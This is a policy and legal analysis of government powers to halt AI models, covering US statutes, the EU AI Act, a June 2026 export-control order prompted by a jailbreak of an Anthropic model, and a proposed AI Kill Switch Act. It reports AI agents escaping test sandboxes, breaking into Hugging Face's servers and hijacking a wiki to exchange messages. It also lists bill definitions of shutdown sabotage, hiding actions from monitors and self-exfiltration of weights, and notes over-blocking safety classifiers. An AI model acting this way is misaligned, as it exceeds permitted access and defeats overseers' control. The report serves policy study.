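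Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, codified as *Title 47 § 606*, is the closest thing in US law to a power to shut down networks. It sets separate conditions for radio and for wire, though commentators often describe it as one broad emergency power. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), for example, presents it as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency".

The president can close radio stations, or let a government department take them over, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. To do the same to wire communications, which include the cables that connect data centres, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The committee report, *Powers of President*, confirms that lawmakers meant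 it for "time of war or threatened war". The president could therefore close a mobile phone mast in response to an outbreak of rogue agents, but he could close a fibre-optic cable only if the outbreak also amounted to a threat of war.

If the president proclaimed a threat of war, he could close wire facilities or have a department run them. The power would end six months after the threat did, or sooner if both houses of Congress voted to end it. Closing a facility would cut off everyone who used it, along with the agents. A data centre also may not count as a facility for wire communication, since the act's definition covers equipment and services incidental to sending messages, and inference is mostly computation.

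Taking over the networks and filtering them is the only method under existing US law that might, in theory, stop all agent traffic. The government would have to compensate the owners and find a way to identify the traffic. The penalties for disobeying an order are also weak. A company that wilfully ignored one would normally be fined no more than $5,000, although an individual could be imprisoned for up to a year.

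### Federal networks, courts and states

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order action within hours, but only on the government's own systems. Federal law allows an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected security threat endangers those systems. In December 2020, after hackers tampered with network software from SolarWinds, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately, before investigators fully understood the incident.

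Such directives apply to federal civilian agencies and to systems that contractors run for them, but not to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or private companies acting for themselves. CISA could tell agencies to stop using a model or to block agents from government websites, like those that OpenAI's agents visited, but it could not have told OpenAI to end its test. The Trump administration has also cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

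A company attacked by AI agents can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, if its losses are large enough. It can seek damages and an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side. This route doesn't require a foreign threat, and it works against domestic companies.

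In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the act over a browser agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that the agent probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court soon put the injunction on hold. If other courts adopt the judge's view, banks could use the same argument against agents that log in with customers' passwords.

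The July breach would have been a harder case. The act prohibits intentional access without authorisation, and OpenAI could say that it never intended its agents to leave the sandbox. Courts have yet to settle whether an agent's intentions, if it has any, count as its developer's. Hugging Face also did not know whom to sue until 20 July. Judges can issue orders against unknown defendants, and Microsoft has won several against the operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But those orders work by seizing servers or web addresses that the attackers use. In 2011, the Justice Department went further and got a court's permission to send a stop command to computers infected with the Coreflood malware. An injunction could similarly require an identified developer to stop inference, though a judge would normally limit it to the conduct that harmed the plaintiff.

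State attorneys general can also seek injunctions under consumer protection laws that prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws fit a product that misleads or harms customers in the state much better than an internal test that goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on AI oversight, according to an article from Rep. Lieu's office. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It allows the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not give the state the power to order a shutdown.

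### Limits on a US order

A president who found none of these statutes suitable might claim a power to act alone. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court in 1952 blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion that later courts have widely adopted, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered giving presidents a seizure power and decided against it.

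If the president ordered an AI halt without statutory authority, the order would probably fall into Jackson's uncertain middle category. Congress has not forbidden such an order, and pending bills are weak evidence of what it wants. But a company could cite the bills that propose shutdown powers to argue that the president does not already have them. Courts would be more likely to uphold an order to stop one model during an attack than a long halt across a whole industry.

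The First Amendment also limits such orders, because courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it takes place. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably protects model algorithms and the text that models generate, but not model weights. They would class a restriction on access to a model's programming interface as a prior restraint. The amendment is a serious problem for an order that targets a chatbot because of what it might tell people, but less of a problem for an order against agents that break into servers, because there the government is concerned with conduct.

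Whether a halt order survives in court may also depend on the government's reasons. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress was mainly concerned with a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data, not with what people said on the app. By contrast, the Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon had abused its constitutional powers when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. The Pentagon applied the label after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company could bring the same challenge against a halt order that appeared to punish it for its position.

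The constitutional right to due process usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government shuts down part of its business. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1981 for orders immediately closing dangerous surface mines, under a law that promised the owners a prompt hearing. A halt order could follow the same model. The June letter to Anthropic fell short of that model in some respects. The House members who wrote to Commerce asked whether the company had received the factual basis for the department's concern or a chance to fix the problem, and what evidence would lead the department to restore access.

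Courts can normally cancel an agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority. Congress exempted most export control decisions from that act, so a company that receives an is-informed letter has to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that the department misjudged the evidence may not be enough. This limited review makes export control attractive to officials who want to move fast, but it is also a good reason to worry about their using it as a general-purpose power to halt AI agents.

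### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Officials can examine how models work, question company staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

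The Commission's powers come in stages. Under Article 91 of the act, it can require a developer to produce documents and other information. If these are not sufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026) gives the same maximum.

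The Commission could use Article 93 to take one model off the European market. Doing so during an attack would be harder, because the article describes no separate emergency procedure and the earlier stages take time. Evaluation also depends on access, and The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

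The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities generally supervise systems built on another company's model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise an agent from OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise an agent that a retailer built on OpenAI's model.

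The act fit the July breach poorly because it generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but several legal experts still think the summer's incidents fall outside the act, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during the test phase, but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

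The official's reading makes practical sense, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the attacking model is on sale. The wording gives it less support, because OpenAI did not set out to run a test in real-world conditions. The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, than about the unreleased research model. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those arising from development, and to report serious incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) identifies the conflict between Article 55 and the research exemption as the central legal question.

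### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the act, Mondaq reports. Some concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of general-purpose models, and the Commission did not name the recipients. In October, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about requests on these subjects, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions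 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there were, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports. OpenAI separately filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed receiving it but would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the act requires such reports "without undue delay".

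Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not found a violation, imposed a fine or restricted a model. The EU was still collecting evidence more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so its powers have not yet worked as a quick way to halt a model.

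### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved much faster in 2023, using data protection law. On 30 March, before finishing its investigation, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority cited a leak ten days earlier that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and no system for checking users' ages.

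The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities temporarily or permanently limit the processing of personal data, including by banning it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded by blocking the service in Italy. In April, the Garante published the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The Garante used the power again in January 2025 against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

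The Italian case shows that a regulator can stop an AI service before completing its investigation, but what the order can cover depends on the law it is based on. This order concerned personal data, so it did not affect OpenAI's research or ChatGPT users in other countries. A similar order today would reach a rogue agent only if the agent was handling the data of people whom the GDPR protects. It would also be more complicated against OpenAI, which has since set up an Irish company to handle European users' data. Ireland's regulator now normally takes the lead, and another country's authority can act alone only in urgent cases, for up to three months.

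The table below compares the existing powers with the five things a halt could target. "Possible" means that the law's wording gives officials or judges a reasonable argument, even if no court has yet accepted it.

| Power | One model | One developer's service | Agents' access to one class of systems | All agent traffic | Development of new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Foreign access only, and disputed | Foreign access only, if Commerce names each model | No | No | Only by restricting foreign staff |
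| IEEPA | Possible with a foreign threat and a foreign interest | Same conditions | Same conditions | Very doubtful | Very doubtful |
| Executive Order 13873 | Models from foreign adversaries' companies | Services from those companies | Only for those companies' products | No | No |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | Doubtful, by reallocating computing capacity |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Only by closing facilities | Only by closing facilities | Possible in war or threat of war | Possible in war or threat of war, by taking over networks | No |
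| CISA emergency directive | Use by federal civilian agencies | Use by federal civilian agencies | Federal civilian systems | No | No |
| Injunction under computer crime law | Possible | Possible, but likely to be narrower | The plaintiff's own systems | No | Unlikely |
| State attorney general | Possible through a court | Possible through a court | Possible through a court | No | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the EU market | Possible, model by model | No | No | Disputed, because of the research exemption |
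| GDPR | Where it processes protected personal data | Yes, for users in the country concerned | Only where personal data is involved | No | Only training on protected personal data |

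## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Export control is the only one of these powers the US government is known to have used to take a commercial AI model away from its users. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by about ten that evening Anthropic had cut off all customers' access to them. The order came a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials were reacting to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, not to anything an AI agent had done. The order is still the closest known case to a national security halt of an AI service.

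### One model in two versions

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations try to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

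Fable 5 was the version for general use. It relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model from answering when a request looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. As a result, someone who found a minor way around them would usually get help only with tasks that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

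Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor because of the Pentagon dispute, and the spread of Mythos had made them worse. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version, but Anthropic later told the government it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the reported flaw may have been only part of the reason for the order.

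### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the flaw within two days of the release. It was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent the same day, but stressed that other companies' models also worried him. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

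An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline less than five hours later.

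Commerce could move this fast partly because it consulted so few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026).

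The speed also depended on conditions that may be missing after an agent breach. Officials knew which company to write to, which they would not have known in the first days after the July breach. Anthropic could switch the models off centrally, and it obeyed an order it thought was wrong.

### An order about foreigners that cut off Americans

The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The licence requirement covered sending a model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign national in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude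 Mythos 5*.

Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter cited both the military intelligence regulation and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the provision on emerging technologies, but did not specify which military intelligence uses the models would make possible. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The letter took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check that might have let its American customers keep access. Customers abroad, including those in allied countries, would still have lost it.

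The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned at the time that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick did not let those employees use Mythos 5 again until 26 June.

### Two accounts of the danger

The day after the shutdown, White House adviser David Sacks said on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw instead of dismissing it as isolated.

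Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the shutdown. It said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. It argued that if regulators recalled models over findings like this, no leading company could release anything new.

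Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including its own older Haiku 4.5.

Much of the dispute is about whether the jailbreak gave ordinary users the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Fable 5 had those abilities behind its safeguards, so officials had some reason to take a way around them more seriously than they would for a weaker model. One administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

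The public evidence about this jailbreak favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a security executive, said only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. However, Anthropic ran the model comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

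Officials could reply that they had about a day to decide, and that a jailbreak found so soon after release suggested there would be more. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. The prospect of more jailbreaks is a reasonable argument for keeping Fable 5 off the market altogether, but it is a weaker explanation for an order that ended soon after Anthropic fixed one flaw.

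Kessler gave the House committee a different explanation in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He told the committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models, was responsible for such assessments. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view correctly, it is hard to see what in CAISI's work would have justified an emergency order.

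### How the restrictions ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, then met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction. Fortune (2026) reported that the officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns.

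They had not published any criteria for deciding when it had done so. On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Commerce who in the administration could restore access and when, and whether Commerce had judged every company's models by the same standard. They wanted an answer by 26 June.

That day, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" in the talks and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

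The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because the government could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. Its earlier return also let some defenders resume repairing their software while Anthropic was still working on Fable 5.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. CAISI also tested the new safeguards. The classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

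Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

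These reported conditions cover Anthropic's future conduct and include no test score that a halted model has to reach. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, and it falls short of the unbreakable safeguards that officials had reportedly demanded two weeks earlier. Another company in the same position would still not know how good a repair has to be. An order about two models might also lead to obligations for models the company had not yet built.

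The order probably sped up the repair, since both sides agree that Anthropic had at first dismissed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to powerful models and their safeguards, along with computing capacity for official testing. But it had already worked with US officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so not all of this cooperation resulted from the order.

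Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could find the technique and turn it into a real attack. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale could have let the two sides argue on 12 June about something more specific than whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously.

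### The costs of 18 days

On 14 June, cybersecurity executives and experts sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the restrictions. More than 100 people had signed it by the time the Associated Press reported on it (*Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions*, carried in Broadband Breakfast, 2026). They argued that the order was dangerous because it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. In their view, defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could get similar results from models the order did not cover, including Chinese ones.

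The argument is strongest for Mythos 5, which had few close substitutes and which Glasswing members could not use for two weeks. Axios reported that the loss also hurt allied countries' cyber capabilities. The argument is somewhat weaker for Fable 5, because the signatories themselves said it was not uniquely good at finding flaws. If so, defenders could mostly have managed with other models.

Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, when the government took its newest product off the market. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* described the planned offering as added pressure on the company to settle. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar actions in the future and that these could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's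 *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei had made much the same proposal in an essay days earlier.

Other companies took notice of the order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". A person familiar with the Anthropic order, quoted by Axios, called it "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now risk defying the White House. Kessler made a similar point when a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools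 at our disposal".

Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. The US courts never decided whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, the customer that had sued, dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short halt can therefore end without a court ever ruling on whether it was legal.

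### The five senators' letter

On 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, and cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason the government could not be passive. But they called the process "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked the administration to work with Congress on a law with public standards.

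In the letter, the senators asked the administration nine questions and gave it 30 days to answer. One was how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can repair, and a capability too dangerous to release. Another was about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, and appeals. The senators also asked what legal authority allowed officials to request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls. Sacks described the 12 June exchange in roughly this way, saying that the administration told Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and imposed controls after the company refused.

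The senators' main economic argument was that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available "will plan around that uncertainty", and that some will choose Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory, which roughly doubled after the June order. That rise reflects what investors expected, but doesn't show whether any customers switched. The senators also mentioned that Hugging Face used a Chinese model in July, but it did so because of an American model's built-in safeguards, not a government order. They tried to connect the two by suggesting that American companies may be making their models too cautious because they fear the government. Fable 5's stricter classifier gives that suggestion some support.

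Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the senators overlooked the main reason companies choose Chinese models, which is that they are cheap and engineers can download and adapt them (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). He agreed that the administration's unpredictability makes the problem worse, but added that China is unpredictable too and might withhold its best models from foreigners. On his account, a clearer procedure for halts would be worthwhile but would not bring many of these customers back.

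On the day of the letter, the administration announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing new models before release. It did not disclose what the framework contained.

### The agents that kept running

The order covered two models, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Businesses had little time to build agents that depended on it, and those that did could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. The disruption was therefore probably much smaller than if a government halted a model that customers had used for a year, or halted every company's agents at once, leaving nothing to switch to.

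The order also should not be credited with stopping dangerous agents. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both took part in the break-ins that Anthropic later found in its own test runs, the earliest of which dates from April, according to a letter to the company from members of the U.S. House of Representatives. Commerce had restricted Mythos 5 for an unrelated reason and never restricted Opus 4.7. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins a month after the order ended.

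## Two proposed shutdown powers: the US AI Kill Switch Act and the UK data centre clause

The June order against Anthropic relied on an export law that Congress had not written for switching off AI models. In 2026, US and UK lawmakers proposed powers designed for that purpose. The US AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down a system. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a clause to a cyber security bill to let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one.

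As of early December 2026, neither power is known to be in force. Both are narrower than some supporters have suggested, because each can be used only after something has gone wrong and may not cover a model its developer has not released.

### Companies and models under the US bill

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced the bill, but whoever drafted this text could not have known about it, which helps explain why the wording fits the breach awkwardly.

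The bill would give the powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would use them through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. It would cover any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The definition includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously, so it covers agents as well as the models behind them.

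The act would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A business that builds agents on another company's model could therefore also be covered if its sales were large enough. The bill exempts organisations that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

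These thresholds could change quickly, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the act becoming law and every year after that. Among other things, the Secretary would have to consider the cost to small businesses, what the systems can do, and how developers make their models' weights available.

### The duty to keep an off switch

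Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down completely. They would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that they or the Secretary had identified as a risk. Stopping inference matters most in a case like the July breach because it also stops a developer's internal use of a model, which cutting off customers does not.

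The bill also describes milder, graduated measures for cases where there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A company could slow inference, limit the computing power available to a system, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors say the act would establish this graduated framework, but the bill only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring it. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could themselves disrupt critical infrastructure.

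### Four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
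- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of lost control include a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and obtaining its own weights.

Of the kinds of covered incident, only unintended conduct has to cause a minimum amount of harm. If an agent hid one trivial action from a monitor, that would be a covered incident, and its developer would have to report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown over something so small would be unlikely. But a company that runs millions of agents could have to send CISA many reports.

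None of the four kinds clearly covers a jailbreak like the one that led to the June order. Fable 5 did not resist a shutdown, hide anything or pursue a goal of its own, and Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by both the June order and the July breach. As written, however, the bill would not have authorised the June order, and the Commerce Department could still use export controls in the same way.

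### How an order would work

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to warn the company or give it a hearing. The order could require any action proportionate to the incident, from suspending one account to a full shutdown.

The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data recorded about how a system is running), tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, all as soon as practicable. CISA would then check compliance, through an audit or inspection if necessary. Without the duty to preserve evidence, a company in a hurry to repair a system could destroy the records that investigators need.

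A company that disagreed with the order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the system would have to stay off in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against government agencies. The bill does not stop the judges from suspending the order while they consider the challenge. Most export control decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, but the bill gives these orders no such exemption, so the company could argue that the Secretary had misjudged the evidence.

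Breaking the act's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day. Defying an order, or failing to carry out the duties that come with it, could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that ignored an order for 18 days, the length of the Anthropic shutdown, could face a penalty of up to $360 million. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a penalty, but could also ask the attorney general to go to court immediately.

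The Secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, though the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no date on which an order expires and no test that a system must pass before it can run again.

### Applying the act to the July breach

The biggest obstacle to using the act against OpenAI in July would have been its exclusion for tests. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Testers often want to know whether a model will resist a shutdown or hide from a monitor. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight. The exclusion is sensible because companies would have a reason to test less if every such finding could lead to a government order.

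OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout the breach, because ExploitGym has a fixed set of tasks and an automatic scorer. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". This suggests a test could qualify for the exclusion even if OpenAI had lost control of the environment.

The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test, because the company had not agreed to take part. On this reading, anything the agents did outside the sandbox was not part of testing. The European Commission official made a similar argument about the EU's AI Act.

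The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI's is closer to its wording, so a court could accept either one. The same dispute would arise over the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, which also happened during tests. Congress could settle it by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system acts outside its test environment.

A second problem is that OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind much of the attack. The bill covers a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the individual model, the bill would not cover OpenAI for its research model. But that reading would also exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026 and so earned nothing the year before. It would exempt every model in the calendar year of its release, when its dangers are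 least familiar. Congress is unlikely to want this, so a court would probably count all of the company's AI revenue. OpenAI would then be covered, and so would the research model if it had used enough computing power.

However, much of the language around the bill concerns released models. The bill refers to "deployment corrections", and the sponsors' announcement describes incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". OpenAI could cite both to argue that Congress did not mean to regulate its internal research.

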